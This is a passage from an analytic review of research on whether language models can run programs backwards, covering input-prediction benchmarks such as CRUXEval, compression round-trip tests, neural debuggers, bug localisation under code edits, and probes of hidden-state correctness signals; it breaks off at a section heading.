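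If no procedure A can exist, C may still be easy to write. Maveli and colleagues use a variant of the Post correspondence problem, in which the question is a pair of lists of strings, such as ["a", "ba"] and ["ab", "a"]. A solution is a series of positions that spells the same text from both lists. Here, taking the first item and then the second gives "aba" both times. A solution may use the same position repeatedly, so there is no general limit on how long it can be, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of lists whether one exists. Checking a proposed solution only requires joining the strings and comparing them:

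```
def c(x, z):
    if not solves(x, z):
        raise ValueError
    return x
```

This function returns x only after checking that the input includes a working solution z. A method that could always find such an input, or report that none exists, would solve the Post correspondence problem, which neither a language model nor anything else can do.

The claim can therefore hold only for some programs. Even for those, inversion usually means choosing a plausible input, because several inputs can produce the same output. Beck and colleagues account for this in their *neural debuggers*, language models trained to step through Python programs in both directions. Going backwards, the models sample from the earlier states that could have led to the current one. Any input that produces the required output can count as correct in a test, but a programmer tracing a failure needs the value that actually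 occurred, which the output may not determine.

### One structure for both directions

Some programming languages use one structure for both directions. *Design and Implementation of a Reversible Object-Oriented Programming Language* (2017) describes a language in which `call` runs a method and `uncall` runs it backwards. If the method contains `data += 5`, uncalling it subtracts 5. The formal rule for `uncall` is the rule for `call` with the memory states before and after execution swapped. This requires that programs never destroy information, so they must undo their own calculations and return an object's values to zero before they can release its memory.

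A transformer has no equivalent of `uncall`. It computes every answer from the first layer to the last, whether it is predicting a program's output or its input, so "running the program backwards" can only mean a forward pass that computes the inverse. In an input prediction task, the 13 is a token in the prompt and the 4 is a token to predict. Training does send error signals back through the layers, but they serve to adjust the weights and don't turn a program's outputs into inputs.

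If the prompt begins with the program, the hidden states at the program's tokens are the same whether the prompt then gives the input 4 or the output 13. Predicting the output and predicting the input therefore start from the same stored information. This doesn't establish the shared structure that the claim requires, since output prediction might use a compiled 2x + 5 while input prediction uses only the program's resemblance to familiar code.

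A model could get from 13 to 4 by reusing the representation it uses to run the program forwards, and only this method fits the claim that it can run a compiled program backwards. If it has reduced the program to the numbers 2 and 5, it can subtract 5 from 13 and divide by 2. The weights that do this may differ from those that run the program forwards, but both sets would use the same stored 2 and 5.

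A model could also search for the input by running the program forwards on several candidates. In a chain of thought it can try them one at a time, and within a forward pass it might test a few in parallel. The search can also use a compiled state, which makes it easy to mistake for inversion, but the model never computes an inverse. McCarthy noted that search works much better when there is a way to tell that a guess is close. With 2x + 5, the output from a wrong guess shows whether to go higher or lower, but with a good hash function it doesn't help choose the next guess.

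The remaining route is to recall a known inverse. A model that recognises a formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit may remember the formula for converting back, without deriving it from the code. Recall could also work on the benchmark by Maveli and colleagues, which uses four standard compression algorithms, including run-length encoding, which turns "aaabb" into the pairs (a, 3) and (b, 2). In one task, the model receives the compression code and a compressed result and has to give the original text. All four algorithms have well-known decoders, so a model that recognised the algorithm could apply the decoder from memory, even if Maveli and colleagues are right that local pattern matching can't solve such tasks.

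CWM's training traces all ran forwards, and Beck and colleagues report that steering its traces can't make it predict earlier states or a function's inputs. CWM may still have learned something about inverses, because its trace format had no way to ask for an earlier state. The researchers therefore reversed the order of the states in recorded executions and trained models, including CWM, on both forward and reversed traces. CWM improved quickly in both directions at the start of this training, which suggests that some of its earlier learning carried over. However, the models trained from scratch were much smaller, so the comparison can't show how much of CWM's head start came from forward traces. The researchers also measured only the models' predictions, so the retrained CWM may use one structure for both directions or a separate one for each.

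## Whether models can work out inputs from outputs

The simplest test of backward reasoning is to show a model a program and an output, then ask for an input that produces that output. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) describe their benchmark, *CRUXEval*, as the first for this task. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one recorded input and its output. The input prediction task hides the recorded input from the model. The benchmark also includes an output prediction task, CruxEval-O, which was used to evaluate CWM.

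Another model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the functions. The researchers gave it the names of 69 standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries and collected about 102,000 candidates. They removed functions that needed heavy arithmetic, long runs or random numbers, so that a good programmer could solve each problem in a minute or so without taking notes. One of the functions amounts to this:

```
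def f(text):
    return text.rstrip("a").rstrip("e")
```

This removes any a's from the end of a string, and then any e's. The recorded input is "xxxxaaee". It doesn't end in an a, so the first step does nothing, and the second step leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 wrongly predicted "xxxx". When asked for an input that returns "xxxxaa", it gave "xxxxaae", which works, though it differs from the recorded input.

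No single reading of the function fits both answers. The answer "xxxx" would be right if the function removed the e's first and then the a's, but then "xxxxaae" would return "xxxx" too. GPT-4 may have found its input by adding a letter that the function strips. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can name a correct input without a correct idea of what the program does.

### Why the two scores can't be compared directly

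The benchmark runs the function on the model's proposed input and accepts any input that produces the required output. This is the only fair rule when several inputs give the same output, but it makes some problems much easier backwards than forwards. For example, one function tests whether a text ends with a given suffix. GPT-4 consistently answered True for a case where the answer is False, even with a chain of thought. In the backward version, the model has to find a text and a suffix that give False, and almost any two strings will work.

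Other functions are harder to reverse. One writes each character of a string followed by its lowercase form. Asked for an input that produces "llaallaakk", GPT-4 answered "LAK", which produces "LlAaKk". The only correct answer is "lalak". GPT-4 was using a chain of thought, so it could have caught the mistake by running the function on its own answer.

Beck and colleagues' largest neural debugger produced a working input for 66.5% of the functions, but the recorded input for only 23.1%. About two-thirds of its correct answers would therefore be marked wrong if only the recorded input counted.

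The original scores for GPT-4 were:

| Setting | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-4, with chain of thought | 75% | 82% |
| Best open models, answering directly | 47% | 44% |

Without a chain of thought, models were slightly better at predicting inputs than outputs. Given the scoring rule, this doesn't mean that predicting inputs is easier for them. A chain of thought raised GPT-4's score by about 19 points on outputs but only 8 on inputs, and it didn't improve input prediction at all for GPT-3.5 or Code Llama 13B. Gu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a model can predict an output by writing out the execution step by step, while finding an input takes harder reasoning.

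### Where current models stand

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro predict the outputs of these functions almost perfectly on the original inputs, but GPT-5.2 does worse on new ones. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested both models on 684 of the functions, and each got 99% right. On ten new inputs per function, Gemini still got 99% right, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. GPT-5.2 was right on every new input for only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini. Renaming the variables lowered GPT-5.2's score to about 76% and Gemini's to 98%.

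The new inputs can't have been much harder in general, because Gemini and the small GPT-5 Nano did about as well on them as on the originals. GPT-5.2 had probably memorised some of the original answers, since the benchmark had been public for almost two years when OpenAI released the model. Memorisation would also distort input-prediction scores, because a model that has memorised a function's recorded input and output can give either one without working it out.

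Nobody seems to have published CRUXEval input prediction scores for the strongest 2026 models working without tools. *Codoku* (2026) reports that an agent based on the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 input and output prediction tasks, each within five minutes. But the agent could run code, so it could have tried inputs until one worked.

For current models with and without a chain of thought, the best figures are for outputs only. The benchmark in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* uses contest programs, textbook algorithms and a library routine, most of them much more demanding than CRUXEval's functions. Each program has a shorter and a longer run:

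| Model | Shorter run, with reasoning | Shorter run, without | Longer run, with reasoning | Longer run, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 46.2% | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5% | 19.2% | 71.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 12.2% | 44.2% | 13.0% |

(For GPT-5.6 Sol, "without" means the provider's minimal setting, so it may still have reasoned a little.) These models do most of their forward execution in written text. The published results don't show whether they depend on written text less when working out inputs, as GPT-4 did, or more, since a chain of thought lets a model try one candidate after another.

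### Compression algorithms in both directions

Maveli and colleagues designed their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, to avoid the problem of multiple valid inputs. Lossless compression should never give two texts the same compressed form, so there should be only one right answer in each direction. The benchmark has 250 texts, including repetitive strings, log lines, configuration files and small tables, and uses four algorithms. One is run-length encoding, and the others work as follows:

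- LZW replaces repeated stretches of text with numbers from a dictionary that it builds as it goes.
- Huffman coding gives common characters shorter patterns of bits.
- Arithmetic coding represents the whole text as one number between 0 and 1.

Each text and algorithm gives a model four tasks. In two, it must produce the compressed form, either by running a supplied encoder or by inverting a supplied decoder. In the other two, it must recover the original text, either by running a supplied decoder or by inverting a supplied encoder. Running the decoder is ordinary forward execution, since the model has the decoder's code and its input, but the paper calls it "input prediction" because the text was originally the encoder's input.

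The researchers tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. The strongest was QwQ-32B, which reasons in text. They also trained it further on 87 to 98 worked examples per algorithm, which another model had written from recorded executions. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts was exactly right, before and after this training:

| Algorithm | Compress by running the encoder | Compress by inverting the decoder | Recover the text by running the decoder | Recover the text by inverting the encoder |
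|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% → 80.0% | 66.8% → 86.0% | 53.2% → 76.5% | 61.2% → 86.0% |
| LZW | 18.0% → 87.5% | 18.7% → 87.5% | 12.6% → 62.5% | 15.4% → 62.5% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% → 78.6% | 41.6% → 84.6% | 2.3% → 30.8% | 2.9% → 23.1% |
| Huffman | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7.9% → 35.0% | 11.1% → 50.0% |

QwQ's results don't support Maveli and colleagues' ranking of the inversion tasks as the hardest. Before training, QwQ did at least as well when inverting a function as when running one, for every algorithm and both kinds of answer. After training, inversion was worse in only one of the eight comparisons, recovering text from arithmetic coding, where it scored 23.1% against 30.8% for running the supplied decoder. That gap may come from a single answer, since 3 and 4 right out of 13 would give those scores. The paper also wrongly cites the 30.8% as a collapse on an inverse task.

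The answer that the model has to produce matters much more than whether it runs a function or inverts one. QwQ never produced a correct Huffman encoding, whether it had the encoder or the decoder, but it could sometimes decode one. With arithmetic coding, it was far better at compressing text than at recovering it. Two other reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, also mostly did at least as well when inverting a function as when running one. Some models without reasoning training did struggle with inversion. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, for example, produced a correct run-length encoding 9.6% of the time by running the encoder, but only 0.8% of the time by inverting the decoder.

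Some of the low scores reflect the benchmark's design. Its arithmetic encoder stores the entire text in a Python floating-point number, which has about 53 bits of precision. At four bits per character, that holds about 13 characters of varied text, but the benchmark's texts run to several hundred. For many of the longer texts, the number therefore doesn't determine the text, and even running the supplied decoder perfectly wouldn't recover it. Compressing may also be easier than it looks. In a related experiment, the researchers accepted any number within about 0.001 of the right one. If the same tolerance applied here, a model would only have to process the first few characters correctly.

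Huffman encoding has the opposite problem. When two characters are equally common, several codes can be equally good, but the scoring accepts only the one that the supplied program produces. A model therefore has to construct a correct Huffman code and also break ties the way the program does.

Maveli and colleagues conclude that models lack the "internal coherence" that trustworthy reasoning about code requires. But low accuracy does not by itself show incoherence. A model that misread an encoder and then decoded its own output using the same misreading would be wrong but consistent with itself. Detecting incoherence would require giving a model its own compressed text and checking whether it recovers the original. The paper describes a check of this kind but reports only separate scores for the four tasks.

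Its results don't establish that the successful models inverted the code, either, because they may have recalled the standard algorithms. The prompts make recall easier, since those for run-length encoding mention an "RLE-compressed string" and the inversion prompts identify the supplied function as an encoder or a decoder. If a model relied on recall, its score would depend on whether it had to compress or recover text, and hardly at all on which function it was given. QwQ's scores largely fit this pattern. None of the four algorithms has an unusual feature, such as a count that is always one too high, that would make a remembered decoder give the wrong answer.

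The training results are open to the same doubt. The worked examples showed programs running forwards, yet training raised QwQ's success rate at inverting the LZW encoder from 15.4% to 62.5%. Learning to run a program may also have taught the model to reverse it. But each algorithm had its own trained version of QwQ, which could specialize in that algorithm. If the examples included decoders as well as encoders, the model could have learned to run both forwards and used whichever the question required.

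The researchers chose open models partly because they could train them, so the benchmark has no scores for the leading closed models. QwQ's failures are weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026.

### Training on reversed executions

Beck and colleagues' neural debuggers, which were trained on both forward and reversed executions, are a direct test of whether a model can learn inversion. The largest started as CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on forward traces of more than 120 million Python functions, along with code from software repositories and programming contests. CWM goes through every line of a run, while a programmer using a debugger usually skips to the interesting parts.

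The neural debuggers learn commands like those of an ordinary debugger. One command moves into a function call, another steps over it, and others jump to a chosen line or to the point where the current function returns. To make the training data, the researchers recorded the variables at each line of real executions, chose random sequences of commands, and added the state each command led to. The data for running programs backwards has matching commands, including one that jumps from a function's return value straight to its arguments.

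Their example is a function that counts how often a letter appears in a word:

```
def count(s, t):
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        n += int(c == t)
    return n
```

In the recorded execution, the word is "berry", the letter is r and the function returns 2. A model given only the 2 can't work out that the word was "berry", because "otto" with the letter o also gives 2. It can only sample a plausible execution.

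On CRUXEval, the researchers asked the model for the input in a single backward jump. For outputs, they used two forward commands, one that jumps to the function's return and another that jumps to the return line and has the model write out all the variables there.

| Model | Training text | Input, one jump back | Output, jump to the return | Output, jump to the return line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
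| 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch | 50 billion tokens | 40.7% | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch | 150 billion tokens | 53.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| CWM, trained further | 50 billion tokens | 66.5% | 77.9% | 83.2% |

The 83.2% is less comparable with the 66.5% than it looks, because the prompt for the command that scored 83.2% includes the line to jump to. The 77.9% comes from a jump to the return where the prompt doesn't give the line, which is closer to the reverse of the jump that asks for inputs. On that comparison, the small models did better backwards than forwards, presumably because any input that produces the given output is marked correct.

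In these tests the models don't write out intermediate states, so they can't try several inputs in text before they answer. The retrained CWM still reached 66.5%, about the same as GPT-4 without a chain of thought. This is some of the best evidence that a model can produce inputs without a written search. But the model may still be searching inside the forward pass, guessing from familiar code, or working out a long input piece by piece as it writes.

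Accuracy on individual steps was lower backwards than forwards. For the largest model, forward accuracy exceeded 90% on the main commands. Beck and colleagues show backward accuracy only in graphs, where it rises throughout training but stays below forward accuracy. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a backward step as wrong unless it matches the recorded state, even if the predicted state was equally possible. In both directions, the models usually identified the next or previous line correctly and made most of their mistakes on the values of variables.

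Accuracy also fell as a jump covered more of the execution. If the models had reduced each function to something like 2x + 5, the number of lines in between should matter much less. The drop suggests that they undo a program piece by piece, as Glück and Kawabe's inverter does, and lose accuracy along the way. For inputs, a simpler explanation is that a shorter jump starts from states that reveal more about the original input. Someone who sees that c was "r" partway through the run has a much better chance of guessing "berry".

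### Whether inversion comes free with execution

The neural debuggers show that a transformer can learn to predict earlier states when its training includes them, but not that learning to run programs forwards is enough. All the models in the table learned both directions, and Beck and colleagues didn't test how well a model trained only on forward traces could find inputs. CWM learned backward steps quickly at first, which hints at some transfer, but it had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary code.

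Results from older models suggest that ordinary training can be enough for some input prediction. Code Llama 34B found a working input for 46.5% of CRUXEval's functions, with no known training on reversed executions. Ordinary code offers some indirect practice, since programmers write tests that pair inputs with outputs and often put an encoder and its decoder in the same file. Many of the benchmark's functions also have inputs that are easy to guess.

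Training directly on the task also has limits. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 examples very similar to the benchmark, half of which used the benchmark's own functions with different inputs and outputs. The trained model matched GPT-4's direct answers at predicting both inputs and outputs, but its accuracy levelled off below 70%.

Scores for newer models will be harder to interpret, because developers now use input prediction as a training task. If a model has practised finding inputs, a high score no longer suggests that the ability came from learning to run code. *More* (2026) describes models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that improve by practising both input and output prediction. Their average score on CRUXEval and a related test rose during training, but the average combines the two tasks, so it can't show whether practising one helped with the other.

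### Success and failure on the same program

If a model uses the same internal representation of a program to predict outputs and to work out inputs, a mistake in that representation should cause errors in both tasks. Gu and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting outputs also tended to be better at working out inputs. But larger models are better at most things, so this correlation is weak evidence about how any one model works. A better test is whether a single model fails on the same programs in both tasks.

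With a chain of thought, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at predicting the output of 54 functions, and all ten attempts at finding an input for 65. Twenty-two functions were in both groups, compared with about four expected if the failures were unrelated. This overlap could arise even if the model didn't form a faulty representation of each program. If it misunderstands a Python operation or has trouble spelling a long string, it will struggle in both directions with any function that involves that operation or string.

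A newer benchmark gives a different picture. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, paired two tasks on each of 445 programs. Going forwards, a model had to list exactly which lines would run on a given input. Going backwards, it had to change that input so that the program entered a branch it had previously skipped. This is easier than recovering an input from an output, since the new input only has to satisfy the conditions that lead to the branch. The best of the 13 models was Claude Sonnet 4:

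| Source of the programs | Forward task right | Backward task right | Both right | Both right if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |

The last column is the product of the two separate success rates, and it almost matches how often Claude got both tasks right. The same is true of GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4. A model's success in one direction was therefore almost useless for predicting its success in the other. Hasanov and colleagues argue that the joint score measures understanding better than either task alone, but for these models it could have been calculated quite accurately from the two separate scores.

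This counts against the idea that errors in a shared representation cause most of the failures, but it doesn't rule out a shared representation. A model might represent the program correctly and then leave a line out of its list, or satisfy the right condition with a badly formatted input. The backward task may also require very little understanding of the whole program. Llama-3.2-3B never listed the executed lines correctly, yet it reached the target branch in 13% of the CRUXEval programs and 21% of the HumanEval ones.

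The kinds of mistakes a model makes could be more informative than how many it makes. If a model misreads an operation in the same way in both directions, the two answers probably draw on the same understanding of the code. Most known examples suggest the opposite. GPT-4's two answers about the function that strips a's and e's imply different orders of operations. Hasanov and colleagues describe string-handling programs for which Claude Sonnet 4 listed the right lines but failed to find a suitable input. In some cases it failed because it confused `splitlines()`, which splits a text at line breaks, with `split()`, which by default splits it at any white space.

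## How models locate bugs

A programmer who debugs a program usually knows which input made it fail, and wants to know which line to change. According to the claim, a model could find that line by running its compiled form of the program backwards. Suppose that the second line of the running example is wrong, and should multiply by 3:

```
y = x + 3
z = y * 2
return z - 1
```

The program fails two tests. It returns 13 instead of 20 for the input 4, and 7 instead of 11 for the input 1. This is a bug in the code, as opposed to an error in the model's own computation, such as losing an answer that an earlier layer had computed.

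### Working back from the expected output

The useful starting point for running the program backwards is the output it should have returned. Starting from the wrong output, 13, only recovers the values that occurred, which are 14, 7 and 4. If the last line is right, z has to be 21 for the program to return 20, and 12 for it to return 11. If the first line is right, running forwards makes y equal to 7 in the first case and 4 in the second. The middle line therefore has to turn 7 into 21 and 4 into 12, and multiplying by 3 does both.

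The same reasoning can test the other two lines, each time assuming that the rest of the program is right:

| Suspected line | Values it receives | Values it has to produce | Repair for input 4 | Repair for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y = x + 3` | 4 and 1 | 10.5 and 6 | add 6.5 | add 5 |
| `z = y * 2` | 7 and 4 | 21 and 12 | multiply by 3 | multiply by 3 |
| `return z - 1` | 14 and 8 | 20 and 11 | add 6 | add 3 |

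Only the middle line has a single repair that passes both tests. With just one test, a repair to any of the three lines would pass, so even running the program backwards perfectly from one failure would not rule out any line.

The forward and backward values disagree everywhere, so finding a disagreement isn't enough to locate the bug. For the input 4, the program has x = 4, y = 7 and z = 14, while the expected output requires 7.5, 10.5 and 21. The middle line stands out only because the same small change to it corrects the output in both tests.

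Locating a bug takes inversion, but also some judgement about what counts as a small change and which mistakes people are likely to make. Rewriting the last line as `return z * 1.5 - 1` would correct the program for every input, so no test could rule that line out. Most programmers would still blame the middle line, because changing one number there is simpler and probably closer to what the author meant.

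Program verification has a more general version of this method. A *postcondition* is a statement that must be true after a piece of code runs, and a *precondition* is one that must be true before. In 1975 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described how to work backwards from a postcondition to the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive precondition that guarantees the postcondition. For an assignment, this means replacing the variable in the postcondition with the expression assigned to it.

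In the example, the result should equal 3(x + 3) − 1. For that to hold, z must equal 3(x + 3) before the last line, so 2y must equal 3(x + 3) before the middle line. The first line sets y to x + 3, so the condition becomes 2(x + 3) = 3(x + 3), which holds only when x is −3. The program is therefore wrong for every other input. This derivation uses only a statement of what the program should compute and doesn't require running any tests.

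Unlike ordinary inversion, conditions also don't require guessing which of several earlier states led to an output, because a single condition describes them all. For a program that always finishes, the weakest precondition describes every starting state that leads to an acceptable output (the preimage of those outputs). A model that located bugs this way would need to represent sets of states, not just recover one plausible input.

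### Keeping a link to the source

The faulty program reduces to 2x + 5, and the two expected outputs fit 3x + 8. (Other functions fit them too, but this one is correct.) A model with only the reduced form could predict that the program returns 13 for the input 4, and could work backwards from an output of 20 to the input 7.5. It could also notice that both numbers in the formula are wrong. But it couldn't identify the faulty line of code, because the formula doesn't preserve the program's separate lines.

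Another program makes the loss clearer:

```
y = x * 2
z = y + 6
return z - 1
```

This program also reduces to 2x + 5 and fails the same two tests, but repairing it takes both a new multiplier in the first line and a new constant in another line. Two programs can therefore have the same reduced form and fail the same tests but have different faults.

Ordinary compilers store debug information, a table that links machine instructions to the source lines they came from. Optimisation makes the table less exact, since one instruction may come from several lines and some variables may disappear, which is why debuggers sometimes show a variable as "optimized out".

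To find bugs in a compiled state, a model needs a record of which line produced each part of that state. Transformers partly have this, because later tokens can attend to the hidden states at each line. The tree of merges that Li and colleagues found in small networks could also preserve a link to the lines, since its lower levels cover short stretches of the program. But the best evidence that language models form compiled states comes from Christensen and colleagues, who blocked access to the program's text or moved the state into another prompt. A model might be able to write a correct translation from such a state even if the state contains no record of which line did what.

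The more completely a model reduces a program to what it computes, the less that reduced form can help locate a bug. The parts of the claim are therefore in tension, unless the model also keeps the program's separate steps or a link back to them.

### Other ways to find the line

A model may identify the buggy line by recognising code that looks like a bug, without reasoning backward. This wouldn't work on the running example, because `y * 2` looks as normal as `y * 3`.

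A model could also compare the code with its stated purpose. If a comment describes the program as "add 3, triple the result and subtract 1", the middle line contradicts the comment. The model needs some understanding of both the code and the comment to find the contradiction, but it doesn't need an input or output.

A model might also have an internal signal that something is wrong with the program as a whole. Such a signal could make the model examine the program more closely or lower its confidence in an answer, but would not by itself identify the line containing the bug.

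Finally, a model can trace the program in a chain of thought, or run tests if it has the tools. It can write that y is 7 and z is 14, notice that the result should be 20, and try changing one line at a time. Replacing the 2 with a 3 and rerunning both tests gives 20 and 11. Software engineers call this mutation-based fault localisation, and it only runs the program forwards. Other established methods compare which lines run in passing and failing tests, but that wouldn't help here because every test runs all three lines. A neural debugger could also step backwards. If a model writes out its reasoning and gets the right answer, that wouldn't show which of these methods it had used internally.

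These explanations differ in what information the model needs. It can recognise a pattern from the code alone, but to compare the code with its purpose, it also needs a description of what the code should do. To work back from an expected output, it needs either that output or a description precise enough to derive it.

### Edits that a compiler would ignore

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a program and a description of what it should do, then asked for the line number of the fault. They started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs of at least 50 lines and put one fault into each test program. The faults were loops with one step too many or too few, misplaced returns, and swapped Boolean or arithmetic operators. They kept a task only if at least one model found the fault, to remove tasks with inadequate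 descriptions.

Most models found fewer than 45% of the faults of any given type. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the ten, found 32% to 59% in Python and 32% to 83% in Java, depending on the type of fault. The 83% is for off-by-one errors and probably comes from a sample of only 24 programs, since all ten models' scores on those errors are multiples of 1/24.

Whenever a model found a fault, the researchers made semantics-preserving changes to the program and asked the same model again. This produced about 750,000 tasks in all. The models failed to find the same fault again in 78% of cases. The effect depended on the type of edit:

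| Edit | Faults found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29% |
| Misleading comments | 26% |
| Code that never runs or has no effect | 20% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | about 17% |

An optimising compiler would ignore nearly all of these changes. It drops comments, usually removes code that can't run, and produces equivalent instructions whatever the variables' names or the order of the methods in a Java file. A model that looked for faults in a compiled form of the program should therefore still find nearly all of them. The result is evidence that these models relied heavily on the text, and the effect of the comments suggests that they worked partly by comparing code with its apparent purpose.

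In one case, a car simulation program moved the car by the wrong vertical offset. The researchers added an unreachable block with a function for logging sensor values, and the model identified a call inside that block as the bug. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a premature `return None` when the program contained little dead code, but missed it after the researchers added four dead-code statements.

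The 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits. Haroon and colleagues describe no control in which a model sees the unedited program a second time. They kept only the faults that a model had found once, and some of those answers must have been lucky, so repeating the same question would also have lost some. The results of repeated edits are consistent with this. In Python, the models found 43% of the faults again after one application of an edit and 29% after eight (in Java, 16% and 9%). The first application in Python thus coincided with a loss of 57 percentage points, and the next seven together with only 14 more. The decline from one to eight shows that the edits do matter, but some of the initial loss might have occurred without them.

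The researchers' main example is also unclear, because the program may contain a second bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found an off-by-one error in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. After the researchers changed some names and added a misleading comment, the model identified the line `result.append(list())` as the error instead. As printed in the paper, that line saves an empty list instead of the arrangement of queens, though the researchers may have shortened it for printing.

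Faults near the start of a program were much easier to find. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the lines and only 6% in the last quarter, although the researchers chose the quarter at random. A method that worked back from the output should do best near the end, where it has few lines to undo. But the models had to give a line number, and late lines in a long file are easier to miscount than early ones. The added comments and dead code would also make counting harder.

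The experiment doesn't directly test whether models can run programs backwards, because the models received no failing test or expected output. To work backwards, a model would have had to invent an input and derive the right result from the description, which some may have done in writing. QwQ, which reasons in text, found only 14% to 17% of the faults in Python, barely more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, so being able to trace an invented example didn't help it much. Successive versions of Claude and Gemini improved by only one or two percentage points, but stronger models have appeared since.

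### Signals that a program is wrong

Several groups have looked inside models for a general signal of correctness. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, ran pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, through four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they subtracted one program's hidden state at the last token from the other's, then found the main direction in which these differences varied. A new program's position along that direction is its correctness score.

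The researchers used the score to pick the one correct program from four candidates. It succeeded 50% to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries, and 41% to 61% on the simpler HumanEval. Asking the models how confident they were succeeded at most 41% of the time on BigCodeBench. In one task, the program had to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a faulty attempt looped over the odd positions instead. The score ranked the correct program higher, but it couldn't identify the loop as the error because it is one number for the whole program.

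The correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written the three wrong ones, so the score might partly detect who wrote the code. Choosing the program to which a model assigned the highest probability gave the right answer only 5% to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench, far less often than guessing, so the two groups clearly differed in style. In a second experiment, the model itself wrote all the candidates, so authorship couldn't help. The best version of the score still improved on a single attempt by 51% on average on BigCodeBench, compared with 33% for a random ranking.

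The follow-up study *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of programs that differ only in the fault. Software made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a 5 with a 6 or `and` with `or`, and the researchers kept the versions that failed the programs' tests. The mistake in the running example would be a typical change. If models have a clear internal signal for faults, these pairs should be ideal for finding it.

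A direction fitted to the BigCodeBench pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83% accuracy. But when used to choose among the benchmark's four candidates, it was right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A direction fitted to the original kind of pair scored 57% on that task. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, where the two scored 48% and 53%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts.

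Perhaps the direction from the damaged copies mostly measures how natural the code looks. A small random change often makes code look odd, and the wrong candidates on BigCodeBench looked more natural to the models than the reference solutions did, which would explain a score below chance. Recognising a model's style isn't enough to explain the better results from the original pairs. If it were, accuracy should have risen when the researchers made a second version of the damaged pairs that added faulty programs rewritten by a language model, but accuracy on the four candidates stayed at 19%.

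Other signals exist before the model writes any code. The prompt-only probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* predicts whether the model, Qwen3-4B, is likely to fail at a problem, but not where a bug will be or whether a particular program is correct. On 444 programming problems, the probe reached an AUC of 0.88, or 0.84 after the correction for prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. This signal apparently didn't help the model repair its code. Qwen3-4B failed 266 problems at first and solved only 20 of them in four further attempts, even with access to the error messages.

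Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a correctness signal is really about the problem. They had two models write ten programs for each problem and trained probes to predict which would pass. They then scored the probes both on all programs together and on pairs of programs for the same problem, where the difficulty of the problem can't help. These are the AUCs for the two models:

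| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder-30B, all programs | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same problem | gpt-oss-20b, all programs | gpt-oss-20b, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a request to judge the finished program | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| At the end of the code, as the model writes it | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| At the end of the prompt, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

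For Qwen, a probe that had seen only the problem did as well as one that had also seen the program, and most of the signal reflected how hard the problem was. The probes for gpt-oss did distinguish between programs for the same problem, but much of that ability disappeared when the researchers trained them on one programming language and tested them on another, where the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.62. Ribeiro and Devanbu always compared programs for the same task, so problem difficulty can't explain their results, but it could explain much of the success of probes used on a mix of tasks.

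Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a coding agent's current program passes its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Similar probes predicted whether the code would parse, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it had broken something that used to work. They also trained probes to predict these properties at later steps, after edits the agent had not yet made. They call the distance over which this works the *latent programming horizon*.

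For the model Laguna-XS.2, predictions of full correctness at the current step had an AUC of about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other. The AUC fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 for predictions some 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to 50 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agent's hidden states anticipate programs it will write much later.

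The same curve could have simpler explanations. Half of the agents' runs had at most two edits, while the typical run lasted 52 steps, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later. A hidden state that encoded only the task's difficulty would also predict success at any distance, which might explain why the curve is flat at the end. The agents also ran tests as they worked, so a hidden state could reflect results that were already in the text. All four properties describe the whole program, so even a real horizon of 25 steps would show only whether the code will be wrong, not where the bug will be.

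### Whether models use these signals

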